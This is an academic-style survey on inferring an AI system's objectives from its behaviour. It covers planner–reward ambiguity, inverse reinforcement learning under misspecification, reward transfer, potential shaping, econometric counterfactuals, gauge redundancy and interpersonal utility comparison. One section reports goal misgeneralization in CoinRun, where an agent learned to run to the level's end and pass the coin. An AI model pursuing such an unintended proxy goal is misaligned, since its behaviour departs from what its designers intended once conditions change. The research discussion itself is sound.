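So far the agent has always chosen the option it believes best meets its objective. People often don't, and neither do many AI systems. An observer then has to infer the objective, the beliefs and the planner, which turns the other two into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann studied this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), where the observer wants to learn a person's reward function in order to help them. They assume that the observer already knows the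 environment and the person's whole policy, so observing more behaviour can't help.

A planner in their sense is a rule that takes any reward function and gives back a policy, including all the mistakes the agent would make. The observer looks for a planner and a reward function that together give the observed policy. Here are some pairs that fit a warehouse robot which usually delivers its parcels:

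| Planner | Reward | What the robot wants, on this description |
|---|---|---|
| Plans well but sometimes drops things | 1 for each delivery | To deliver parcels |
| Does what the planner above would do with the opposite reward | −1 for each delivery | To prevent deliveries, which it is hopeless at |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the robot in fact does, 0 for anything else | To do exactly what it does |
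| Takes the same actions whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | Nothing |

Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the last planner ignores the reward and we can replace the zeros in the last row with anything. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly this can affect a helper. Whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its regret (the return lost by not following the best policy) at least half the largest regret possible.

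The natural response is Occam's razor. The planner that gets everything backwards looks contrived, so perhaps a preference for simple explanations would remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it would not. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and their argument has three parts:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, whatever it is. A short addition to its program runs the planner on the reward and so produces the whole policy. Another short addition turns the policy into "take these actions whatever the reward is" and attaches a reward of zero. The pair in which the robot wants nothing is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. The same goes for the pair in which it wants to do what it does.
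2. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few more symbols, so the robot that hates deliveries is about as simple as the robot that wants them.
3. The pair that people would consider correct is probably more complex than these, because it has to specify how strong each of the agent's biases is.

Their example for the third part is anchoring. In one experiment, people changed how much they were willing to pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To describe correctly what these people wanted, we have to know how much of each price was due to bias. We can't learn this from their behaviour alone, because people from different cultures disagree about what counts as a mistake, and even one person can judge it differently on different days.

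### How strong the argument is

Armstrong and Mindermann present the third part as a conjecture and call the arguments for it "mostly qualitative". The conjecture is more plausible for people than for simple machines. A program containing the rules of chess and a search method is far shorter than a list of every move a chess computer would make, so the intended pair may well be among the simplest for the computer. Even then, it would only tie with the other simplest pairs, and the other two parts of the argument would still hold.

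They also acknowledge that a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the intended pair has the shortest possible program. They therefore restrict the result to languages that can briefly express basic operations such as "choose the highest", but admit that a reasonable language has no settled definition.

A few extra symbols may matter more than the argument suggests. In the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each additional binary digit in a program halves the probability of the explanation. Ten more digits make it about a thousand times less likely, so a slightly more complex pair might be much less likely. This counts against the robot that wants nothing, if building it really takes extra steps, but not much against the robot that hates deliveries. A programmer can write that robot with "choose the lowest" in place of "choose the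 highest" and −1 in place of 1, instead of adding two reversals to the ordinary robot, and the resulting program is about as long as the ordinary one.

People do often agree when they attribute desires and mistakes to one another. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how rational they are. They call these normative assumptions, and compare the problem to Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. A simple normative assumption is that agents usually do better than chance at getting what they want. That would exclude the robot that hates deliveries, but it wouldn't determine how to treat anchoring.

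### When the assumed planner is wrong

In practice, researchers avoid the problem by assuming a planner. In inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer rewards from behaviour, they usually assume that the agent is optimal or Boltzmann-rational. With the planner fixed, only the invariances described earlier remain, such as potential shaping. But if the assumed planner is wrong, they attribute the agent's planning habits to its values.

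Suppose the agent in the two-route task is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5. It values the later prize of 8 at only 4, so it usually takes the direct route for 5. An observer who knows the other rewards but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 mistakes this impatience for a weaker interest in the later prize, and infers that its reward is about 4.4, because that would be worth 4 after discounting. If someone then lets the agent choose between the two prizes with no delay for either, the observer expects it to take the 5, but it takes the 8.

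Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the effect of errors in the planning model as the central practical question about inverse reinforcement learning. No model of human behaviour will ever be exactly right, and a slightly wrong one could make the inferred reward slightly wrong or very wrong. Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions for how far behaviour may depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward becomes unreliable.

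As Skalse and Abate report, Chan and colleagues found in experiments in 2021 that wrong models of behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred reward, and that better models reduce them. Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that a mistake about which options the agent had can be catastrophic. If the robot took the tunnel because someone had locked the gate to the yard, an observer who doesn't know about the gate will infer the wrong preferences. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the planner from data instead of assuming it, but ran into significant practical difficulties.

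### The unused gym membership

Getting the planner exactly right is still not always enough. So far we have assumed exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion. Psychologists have evidence that hyperbolic discounting, in which the value falls steeply at first and then more slowly, describes people better. A common version divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t.

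*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards has a reward of 30. Going home at any point has a reward of 0. The person divides rewards one step away by 2 and rewards two steps away by 3. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems better than going home. Once the person has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. Reversals like this can happen with every kind of discounting except exponential.

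It is no longer clear what counts as acting optimally, so the same reward and the same discounting lead to three kinds of behaviour:

- A resolute agent keeps to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises.
- A naive agent makes the best plan at each moment without expecting to change its mind, so it buys the membership and goes home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees that it won't exercise, so it never buys the membership.

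Now suppose an observer knows that the person is naive, knows exactly how they discount, and even knows how often they make mistakes of each size, as with the Boltzmann-rational agents described earlier. The costs and benefits above explain the unused membership. So does a quite different reward function, in which buying the membership is worth 1, exercising costs 1 and its later benefits are worth nothing:

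| | Buy | Exercise | Benefits | Advantage of buying over going home | Advantage of exercising over going home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | 1 | −1 |
| Likes having a membership | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A naive agent's choices, including how often it makes mistakes, depend only on the last two columns, so the two people behave identically in this environment. But they would need different help. If we replace their hyperbolic discounting with exponential discounting at 0.9 per step, the best plan for the person who wants to be fit is to exercise, and the best plan for the other is to buy the membership and go home.

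Skalse and Abate prove that this is the normal situation. Their theorem covers nearly every environment in which tasks end after a limited number of steps. In these environments, every reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but a different best policy under the consistent discounting we want to apply, unless the person discounts the first step of delay by the same factor. The result concerns one environment at a time, so a second environment may still distinguish the two people. If both were offered a membership of a gym that has closed, only the one who likes having a membership would buy it.

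### What each view says about the split

For a constructivist, the facts about the robot and the rain are the products of probability and utility, such as 3 for a tunnel delivery in rain, and dividing them into belief and desire is a matter of convention. Baccelli notes that these products are enough to predict much of an agent's behaviour. That would satisfy an engineer who only wants to know the robot's route, but not Mrs Smith, who has to decide whether to have the operation. Interpretationists would say that the normative assumptions are part of what makes an interpretation good. If a robot delivers parcels, it is a bad interpretation to say that it hates deliveries but constantly makes them by mistake. On this view, the robot's values depend partly on its interpreters' standards.

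Structural realists who use the test for sameness from *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* should treat the cases differently. The two descriptions of the rain fail the test, because a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.25 for rain and 0.75 for dry weather, and no fixed rule could turn 0.5 into both numbers. Rotation fails too, because it turns one probability of 0.25 into four different numbers. In each of these two cases, the descriptions therefore attribute different inner states to the agent, and at most one of them is right.

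Reversing both the planner and the reward passes the test, which is more surprising. Multiplying every reward by −1 is a fixed rule, and reversing the planner as well leaves the behaviour unchanged for every reward the robot might have had. As far as this structure goes, the robot that wants deliveries and the robot that hates them but always acts against its own preferences are the same robot described in two ways. The danger Armstrong and Mindermann describe arises when a helper takes the reward from one description and maximises it with a planner from the other. The robot that wants nothing is a real alternative, however, because changing its reward would never change what it does.

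A realist can also look for evidence other than choices, perhaps most easily by asking the system for a forecast. But if the system is rewarded for accuracy, its forecast is another bet. Mr Smith would forecast that his wife will live if her death would leave him too devastated to care about his score. A forecast is better evidence of belief if nothing the system cares about depends on it, or if we can find the internal quantity that the system uses for both forecasts and choices. Suppose a component of the robot reads 0.5 for rain and for other events that happen half the time. Anyone who claimed that the robot gives rain a probability of 0.25 would have to explain why the component's readings need a different scale for rain.

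Engineers could test whether the robot plans towards a goal by changing the part that seems to hold the reward and seeing whether the robot works out a new route by itself. If they have to rewrite its response to each situation separately, then describing it as planning towards a goal is wrong about how it works internally, however well the description fits its behaviour. This test requires a part that holds the reward, and Belrose and Pope doubt that training usually produces one. If they are right about a particular network, there may be no boundary inside it between its values and its planning.

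## Whether equivalent objectives stay equivalent in a new environment

Two objectives are equivalent only over some range of situations, and a difference that has no effect inside that range can control behaviour outside it. For example, a person who wants to be fit and a person who likes having a gym membership might behave identically while their gym is open. If it closed and they were offered a membership anyway, only the second would have a reason to accept.

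The warehouse chute shows how easily this happens. It drops a parcel into bin 1 or bin 2 with equal probability. Suppose one robot's reward function gives 4 for bin 1 and 0 for bin 2, while another's gives 0 for bin 1 and 4 for bin 2. Each robot gets an average reward of 2 from the chute. If they can also leave the parcel on a shelf for a reward of 1, both use the chute. Then someone knocks the chute, and 90% of parcels start landing in bin 1. The average reward from the chute is now 3.6 for the first robot and 0.4 for the second, so the first keeps using it and the second switches to the shelf.

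Before the knock, the two reward functions differed only by successor redistribution, and no one could have told the robots apart by watching them. An engineer who dismissed the difference as a matter of notation would have had no warning of the switch.

### How badly a learned reward can transfer

Suppose an observer infers a reward function from a system's behaviour in one environment and uses it in a second, where some actions lead to their possible results with different probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that, whatever expected reward one picks for each of those actions in the second environment, some reward function gives exactly those values and still fits everything the observer saw in the first. The observer's error about those expected rewards can therefore be arbitrarily large.

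The proof uses two equations per action. If x and y are the rewards for the bins, the old warehouse requires 0.5x + 0.5y = 2. To make the chute worth 100 in the new one, we also need 0.9x + 0.1y = 100. Two different sets of odds always give two independent equations, so a solution always exists. Here it is x = 124.5 and y = −120.5. To make the chute worth −100 instead, we can use x = −125.5 and y = 129.5.

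Skalse and colleagues conclude that data of this kind are too ambiguous to guarantee transfer to a different environment. But their theorem allows rewards of any size, and a slight change in the odds changes the chute's value greatly only if the rewards are enormous. If the odds moved only to 51% and 49%, the rewards would have to be 4,902 and −4,898 for the chute to be worth 100. An observer who knew that every reward lay between 0 and 4 would know that the chute was still worth between 1.96 and 2.04. Small changes in the environment are therefore much less dangerous when we have independent reason to think the rewards are moderate.

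The theorem also requires rewards that can depend on the next state. Many researchers use rewards that depend only on the current state and action, which leaves nothing to redistribute. Skalse and colleagues point out that inferring a reward of this kind assumes the system is indifferent to the next state, which may be false. The restriction removes the ambiguity by ruling out robots like these two. With a flat reward of 2 for using the chute, we would predict that both robots carry on after the knock.

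### What potential shaping survives

Potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment, so a change to the environment, such as a knock to the chute, can't reveal that the reward was shaped. Changing the discount factor can reveal the shaping, because the shaping formula includes the discount factor.

In the two-route task, potentials of 2 at A and 10 at B turned rewards of 5, 0 and 8 into 3, 7 and −2. With a discount factor of 0.9, both versions favour the route through B by 2.2. If we lower the discount factor to 0.5 and keep both versions' rewards the same, the original version gives 5 for the direct route and 0.5 × 8 = 4 for the route through B, so the system takes the direct route. The shaped version gives 3 for the direct route and 7 + 0.5 × (−2) = 6 for the route through B, so the system goes through B.

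Even when the discount factor is unchanged, shaped rewards stay equivalent to the original ones in a new environment only if we apply the formula again to each new step. Suppose someone reroutes the path from A to B so that it leads straight to the end. The original rewards are now 5 for the direct route and 0 for the rerouted path. The formula turns these into 5 − 2 = 3 and 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2, and the gap is still 5. But if an engineer had stored one number for each action, including 7 for taking the path towards B, the system would get 7 for the rerouted path and 3 for the direct route, so it would wrongly choose the rerouted path.

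If rewards may depend on the next state, potential shaping leaves optimal behavior unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor. If they may depend only on the state and action, shaping leaves it unchanged only under the dynamics (the probability that each action leads to each next state) used to calculate the shaping. Copying such a reward to a new environment can therefore change which behavior is optimal. But this also helps anyone trying to infer a reward, because behavior in a second environment can distinguish rewards that were equivalent in the first.

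### Watching a system in several environments

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) counts two reward functions as equivalent only if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, dynamics and discount factor. Amin and Singh assume that rewards depend only on the state and that tasks never end. Under these assumptions, only positive affine transformations of a reward function produce an equivalent one. They call this remaining ambiguity "representational" and use "experimental" for ambiguity that further environments could remove. Their distinction is a version of the one between redundancy and underdetermination.

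An agent that always takes the shortest route to square x of a maze illustrates experimental ambiguity. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little and pass through y whenever a shortest route allows. Moving the walls can show which is true. In one maze, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y. This shows that it values y and gives some idea of how much.

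An experimenter who could build any environment could find every reward to any precision, apart from the scale's zero and unit. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states. The next step is to apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's method to the other states, by building environments where the agent can either stay in a given state forever or gamble between the best and the worst. One environment can test many states at once, so doubling the number of states adds only a few environments.

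Two environments can be enough to identify the rewards of agents that sometimes take worse actions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that earn a bonus for keeping their actions random and whose rewards depend on the state and action. With 10 states and 4 actions, an observer has to find 40 rewards. The policy supplies only 30 independent probabilities, three per state, which leaves 10 numbers free, one for each state. Comparing the policies of two agents with the same rewards in different environments gives 40 equations for 20 unknown state values, 10 per environment. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the rewards up to one constant.

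Observing an agent under two discount factors can also distinguish rewards that fit its behavior equally well under one. In the two-route task, an agent of this kind goes through B about 90% of the time with a discount factor of 0.9, and about 27% of the time with the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.5. The log-odds are 2.2 and −1. Only the reward for finishing from B comes late enough to be discounted, so the 3.2 difference in log-odds must equal that reward times the 0.4 difference in discount factors, which makes the reward 8. The shaped reward of −2 fits the first agent perfectly but predicts that the second would go through B about 95% of the time.

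Cao and colleagues warn that the calculation becomes fragile if the environments are too similar. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the log-odds would differ by only 0.08, and an error of 0.04 in measuring that difference would shift the inferred reward by 4. Sometimes a second environment doesn't help at all. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this happens when shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same new reward function in both.

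Observing a system in a second environment can also show that no single reward explains its behaviour in both. In that case, either its objective differs between the environments or the observer is wrong about how it plans. One environment cannot reveal this, because any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is the best policy for some reward. With two environments there are more equations than unknowns, so two policies chosen at random would almost never share a reward.

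These methods assume that the system understands each environment it acts in. If nobody tells the second warehouse robot about the knock, it will keep using the chute, and an observer who thinks it knows the new odds will wrongly infer that it doesn't mind bin 1. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests observing one system while its environment changes over time, but this too works only if the system adapts to the changes.

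### Choosing which environments to watch

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) study which environments are worth using to teach a reward. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, they prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave an ambiguity that matters in another. This can happen in one direction only. In their example, two small grids contain the same two kinds of square in different arrangements. Every reward that fits the best behaviour in the first grid also works in the second, but some rewards that fit the second fail in the first.

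They then generated sets of 50 grids, held out 10 from each, and had a teacher choose grids that complemented one another. The learned reward led to perfect behaviour on the held-out grids, and the teacher used about four to seven grids on average. Spreading the same amount of feedback at random used slightly more grids but worked much less well, so the choice of grids mattered more than the number. However, the teacher already knew the true reward, which nobody does when studying an unfamiliar AI system.

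Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop that assumption. Their learner estimates the reward from the demonstrations so far, then picks the environment where the next demonstration should reveal the most. They prove that its loss in any new environment has two parts. One shrinks with more demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, so more demonstrations there can't reduce it.

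The learner watched 100 demonstrations drawn from a varied set of ten environments and was then tested on 1,000 unseen ones. Its worst loss was about 0.13 when it chose where to watch, 0.20 when it took the environments in turn and 0.24 when it stayed in one. The best version skipped a preliminary phase that the proof requires, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. In a set of mazes, the learner often chose ones with every goal walled off. The expert wandered at random in those mazes, which showed that it valued all the ordinary squares equally.

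### Predicting behaviour without knowing the reward

Economists faced this problem before computer scientists did. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so a model that only describes past behaviour will mislead policymakers planning something new. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which had been very high for so long that past data could hardly show what a cut would do. Economists instead estimated what car owners wanted and used that to compute how they would respond to a cut.

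But past behaviour fits many sets of preferences. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows that some predictions are the same for all of them. The paper simulates a firm that decides each period whether to operate in a market. The firm pays an entry cost and then a fixed cost while it stays, and it receives a scrap value for its equipment when it leaves. Researchers seldom have data on these amounts, so they often assume that one of them is zero. The table gives the true amounts and two estimates based on such assumptions, along with the probability that a firm outside the market enters when demand is low.

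| | Entry cost | Fixed cost | Scrap value | Entry now | Entry with a subsidy of 0.9 | Entry with 10% off the entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True amounts | 9 | 5.5 | 10 | 73.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Assuming no scrap value | −0.5 | 6 | 0 | 73.0% | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| Assuming no fixed cost | 113.5 | 0 | 120 | 73.0% | 80.3% | 99.8% |

The three rows are potential-shaped versions of one another, with a discount factor of 0.95. Giving the state of being in the market a potential of 10 turns the first row into the second, and a potential of −110 turns it into the third. A subsidy of 0.9 adds the same amount to each version, so they remain equivalent. Taking 10% off the entry cost, however, is worth 0.9 in the first row and 11.35 in the third, and in the second it becomes a small tax because the estimated entry cost has the wrong sign.

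Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that predictions are safe when a policy adds a known amount to a payoff or removes an option. They are rarely safe when a policy changes payoffs by a percentage. They are usually not safe when it changes the dynamics, although they can be if the change affects only quantities that researchers can measure, such as demand. When applied to data on American farmland, two models with different assumptions predicted the same long-run response of land use to crop returns, but opposite responses to a change resembling a fertiliser tax.

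The same approach would suit an engineer who can't tell which reward function the warehouse robot has. If the engineer adds a bonus of 1.5 for using the shelf, the robot should switch to it under either reward function, since 2.5 is more than 2. The engineer can rely on this without knowing which bin the robot prefers, but has to find out before altering the chute.

### The coin at the end of the level

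The coin game mentioned earlier comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which gave this kind of failure its name. In the game, CoinRun, the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so rewarding the agent for reaching the end would have led to the same behaviour as rewarding it for getting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the enemies skilfully but often ran past the coin.

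More training of the same kind doesn't help. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023) trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, and still learned to go to the end rather than to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

Those levels didn't rule out an agent that collects coins near the end and ignores all others, so something about how the network learns must have favoured the simpler goal. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about inferring rewards. If two environments have very different reachable states, a reward learned in the first and applied in the second will mostly reflect the learning method's tendencies.

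Among the studies discussed so far, the clearest sign of something similar in a language model is that the model sometimes picked up a useless key on Arghal and colleagues' grids. In most games a key helps the player, so picking up keys and picking up whatever helps would usually lead to the same moves, and the moves would differ only when a key is useless. This is weaker evidence than the coin because the CoinRun researchers controlled every training level, whereas the explanation for the key depends on a guess about the text the model learned from.

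### Who decides what is possible

All these results compare reward functions over a chosen set of environments. Amin and Singh's definition covers every conceivable environment with a given set of states, including mazes where one step carries the agent from a bottom corner to a top one. They call an experimenter who could build all of these environments "omnipotent", and think a realistic experimenter might only be able to move walls. The omnipotent experimenter could detect some differences between reward functions that the realistic one never could. Whether those differences are factual depends partly on what an objective is.

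Constructivists count dispositions that nobody will ever test. For them, the two warehouse robots differ even if nobody ever knocks the chute, because only one is disposed to switch to the shelf. Lowering a robot's discount factor changes the robot rather than its surroundings, so constructivists can still treat potential shaping as notation. They have trouble deciding which dispositions to leave out. A CoinRun agent will press some button in response to a screen of random dots, and if such responses count, hardly any simple objective will fit the agent.

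Interpretationists can leave out the random dots, because attributing goals to the agent doesn't help predict what it does with them. The range of situations they choose depends on what they want to predict. Someone who will only run the agent on levels with the coin at the end can say that it wants the coin without making worse predictions. The choice needn't be arbitrary, because engineers can list the changes that are likely to happen, such as a chute getting knocked or a coin being moved, and check whether the candidate objectives imply the same behavior after each one.

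Physicists use the laws of motion to determine which universes are possible. Reinforcement learning theory gives structural realists less guidance about which cases to consider, because it allows any dynamics but leaves people to decide whether a reward may depend on the next state. If it may, potential shaping doesn't affect optimal behavior in any environment with the same discount factor; otherwise, it can change that behavior in a new environment. A structural realist therefore needs evidence about what the system's internal reward depends on before saying which differences between objectives are redundant.

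Some realists identify an objective with the inner state that causes the behaviour. For them, identical behaviour is only evidence that two systems have the same objective, however many environments it is observed in. They can also experiment on the system itself, for example by changing its discount factor and watching which way it goes at A. But their interpretation of an inner state still depends on which environments they use. A researcher who had only the original CoinRun levels could find the component that steers the agent to the right-hand end, confirm that changing it changes where the agent goes, and mislabel it "coin".

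## Whether the size and sign of reward mean anything

The size of a reward may matter when it is compared or combined with another reward, even if it makes no difference within one system. Doubling the warehouse robot's reward leaves its best policy the same in any warehouse. But if a company has to choose between two robots that need the same charging point, or train one model on two rewards at once, someone has to put the two rewards on one scale.

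### A distance that neither fleet contains

Physicists have debated the same possibility for position. In *Why Gauge?* (2013), Carlo Rovelli imagines a world that contains only N spaceships in a line. The ships can measure only the distances between them, so shifting the whole fleet makes no detectable difference. The N − 1 distances between neighbours describe the fleet completely, and the position of any single ship looks like a gauge redundancy. A second, distant fleet of M ships has M − 1 such distances.

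When the fleets meet, one more distance appears, the gap between the last ship of the first fleet and the first ship of the second:

- separate fleets: (N − 1) + (M − 1) = N + M − 2
- joined fleets: N + M − 1

For example, a line of three ships has 2 distances between neighboring ships, and a line of four has 3. If the two fleets form a single line of seven ships, there are 6 distances. The five distances within the fleets don't determine the sixth, which is the gap between them. Subtracting a position in one fleet from a position in the other gives that gap, but both descriptions left out positions. Rovelli concludes that redundant quantities, such as these positions, let one system couple to another.

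The joined system gains more variables in three-dimensional space. Giulini (2026), in *The Meaning and Facets of Symmetry in Physics*, shows that joining two groups of at least three particles adds six variables, three for one group's position relative to the other and three for its relative orientation. Rovelli (2020), in *Gauge is more than mathematical redundancy*, gives the example of a black hole, whose position and velocity are redundant in the equations when it is modeled on its own. Real black holes, however, have a position and velocity relative to their galaxies.

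Philosophers of physics have disagreed about how much this explains. Vidotto (2022), in *The relational ontology of contemporary physics*, sides with Rovelli and treats gauge quantities as redundant only when a system is considered in isolation. Gomes (2019), in *Holism as the empirical significance of symmetries*, agrees that the states of the parts may not determine the state of the whole. Gomes would remove redundant quantities from a description of the entire universe, which has nothing else to couple to, but keep them for any part of it. In *Gauging the boundary in field-space* (2019), Gomes objects that Rovelli doesn't say which redundant quantity to keep. Either the position of one ship or the fleet's centre of mass would work, but the choice has to suit a second system that is not yet known.

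Teh (2013), in *Some remarks on Rovelli's 'Why Gauge?'*, accepts that redundant quantities carry information about possible couplings but thinks the story of the fleets only partly fits particle physics. The fleets are the same kind of thing and each could exist alone, but the usual theory of charged matter already presupposes the electromagnetic field. Nobody can therefore count the variables of matter and field separately and compare the sum with the number in the combined system. Guay (2017), in *Why gauge? Rovelli and Teh on electrodynamics*, partly agrees and offers an example from condensed-matter physics that fits Rovelli's account better. Rivat (2023), in *Wait, Why Gauge?*, is the harshest critic and finds the link between gauge freedom and coupling "too thin to be compelling". Light can interact with electrons through terms that contain no redundant quantity, and some theories of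 interacting particles have no gauge redundancy at all.

Rivat's and Teh's objections concern why the best theories in physics contain so much redundancy. They don't affect the arithmetic in the ship example, which is enough to show that a quantity can be redundant in each of two systems taken alone but factual when the two are considered together.

### The unit that two utility functions lack

Suppose an engineer has to choose between options X and Y on behalf of two AI systems, A and B, and picks the option with the higher total utility.

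| Option | A's utility | B's utility | Total | B's utility, doubled | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The first total favours X and the second favours Y, even though doubling B's utilities does not change what B would choose on its own, whether among outcomes or lotteries.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method leaves the unit of each person's utility scale arbitrary. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) points out that utility functions alone therefore give no meaning to the claim that the gap between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the gap between beer and vodka for Bob. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility.

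How much the scales need to have in common depends on the rule for combining them. A rule based on totals needs only a common unit, because adding 10 to all of B's utilities raises the totals for X and Y equally. A rule that favors whoever is worse off also needs a common zero. Adding 10 to B's utilities makes A count as worse off under both options, so the rule picks X, which is better for A. Adding 10 to A's utilities instead makes B count as worse off under both, so the rule picks Y, which is better for B.

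The best-known argument for adding utilities at all comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, acknowledged that the old idea of social welfare as a sum had not survived the criticism of Pareto's school. His aggregation theorem revives it from three assumptions:

- Each individual's ranking of lotteries meets the conditions of expected utility theory.
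- So does an overall ranking, which says which lotteries are better all things considered.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall ranking matches a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with positive weights.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Equal weights on the original utilities favour X, while doubling B's weight favours Y. Both rankings satisfy all three assumptions because A and B disagree about X and Y. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

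The second gap, which Amartya Sen and John Weymark pointed out, is that utility may not measure well-being. Suppose one option gives two people utilities of 9 and 0, and another gives them 4 each. The first has the higher total utility, 9 against 8, but if well-being is the square root of utility, the second has the higher total well-being, 4 against 3. Greaves replies that before decision theory, the word "well-being" was too vague to settle which of these scales it referred to. On this view, Harsanyi was free to adopt the utility scale, and his disagreement with Sen is mostly about words.

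Several proposals would supply the missing unit. The zero–one rule sets everyone's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. Sen objected that other rules are just as even-handed, such as setting the worst option to 0 and making each person's utilities add up to 1. Applying the zero–one rule separately to each decision also makes the result depend on which other options are available. With only X and Y on offer, each system gives 1 to its favourite and 0 to the other, so the options tie. If a third option, Z, has utility 0 for A and 1.2 for B, adding it lowers B's rescaled utility for Y from 1 to 0.5. X then beats Y, although neither system's preferences have changed.

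Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer to rescale everyone's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. They argue that this is the best way to give each person, or each moral theory that someone finds plausible, an equal say. They also show that all rules of this type can produce circular preferences if applied separately to each decision. When there are only two options, such a rule amounts to majority voting. If one person ranks three options X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

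Fixing the scales once for all decisions avoids the circles, but it requires a probability for every set of options someone might face. Giving everyone an equal say may also be the wrong aim, because someone who barely cares which option wins gets as much influence as someone who cares a great deal. People can also gain by misreporting their preferences, and *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on the Alignment Forum, states that no method of this general kind can prevent this unless it lets one party dictate the result.

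Another approach is to base the unit on experience. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* uses the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive, an idea from the economist Francis Edgeworth. This unit doesn't depend on anyone's notation. But people who perceive finer differences would count for more, and it is unclear what the unit would be for an AI system.

Harsanyi also imagined an observer with an equal chance of being anyone in society. The observer would have to compare being A under X with being B under Y, which is the comparison we were trying to make. John Rawls used a similar thought experiment and concluded that the observer would protect the worst-off rather than maximise the total.

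This resembles the case of the fleets. Once we set aside the zero and the unit, A's utilities for N outcomes contain N − 2 meaningful numbers, and B's utilities for M outcomes contain M − 2. Ranking options by total utility takes one more number, the size of B's unit relative to A's. This is only an analogy, because neither Rovelli and his critics nor these writers on utility connect the two subjects. Rovelli also says in a footnote that the need to express quantities in units "is not related to gauge invariance".

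The analogy also fails in another way. The gap between the fleets exists whether or not anyone has a use for it, and the ships can measure it, but nobody knows what to measure in A and B to find the exchange rate between their utilities. If a company builds a controller that chooses for both systems and meets Harsanyi's assumptions, its choices will reveal the weights it gives their utilities, as long as A's and B's preferences are different enough. But those weights are a fact about the controller and don't show how much either system cares.

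When two systems share internal machinery, as the helpful and evil characters played by one language model partly do, a realist about inner states might hope that some internal quantity provides a common unit. The realist would still have to show that equal amounts of that quantity mean the same thing in both characters.

### Several rewards in one training run

When companies train a language model on more than one reward model, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety, they have to choose how to weigh the scores against each other. Reward models fitted to people's comparisons do have a unit of sorts, because under the Bradley–Terry model the gap between two scores determines how often raters prefer the higher-scoring response. But this unit measures how consistent the raters are, rather than how much the difference between the responses matters.

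Suppose raters find the first of two responses more helpful 73% of the time and the second safer 88% of the time. The gaps in score are about 1 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, so the sum of the scores favours the second response. If clearer instructions had led raters to find the first response more helpful 95% of the time, the helpfulness gap would be about 2.9 and the sum would favour the first, even though the responses and the importance of safety had not changed.

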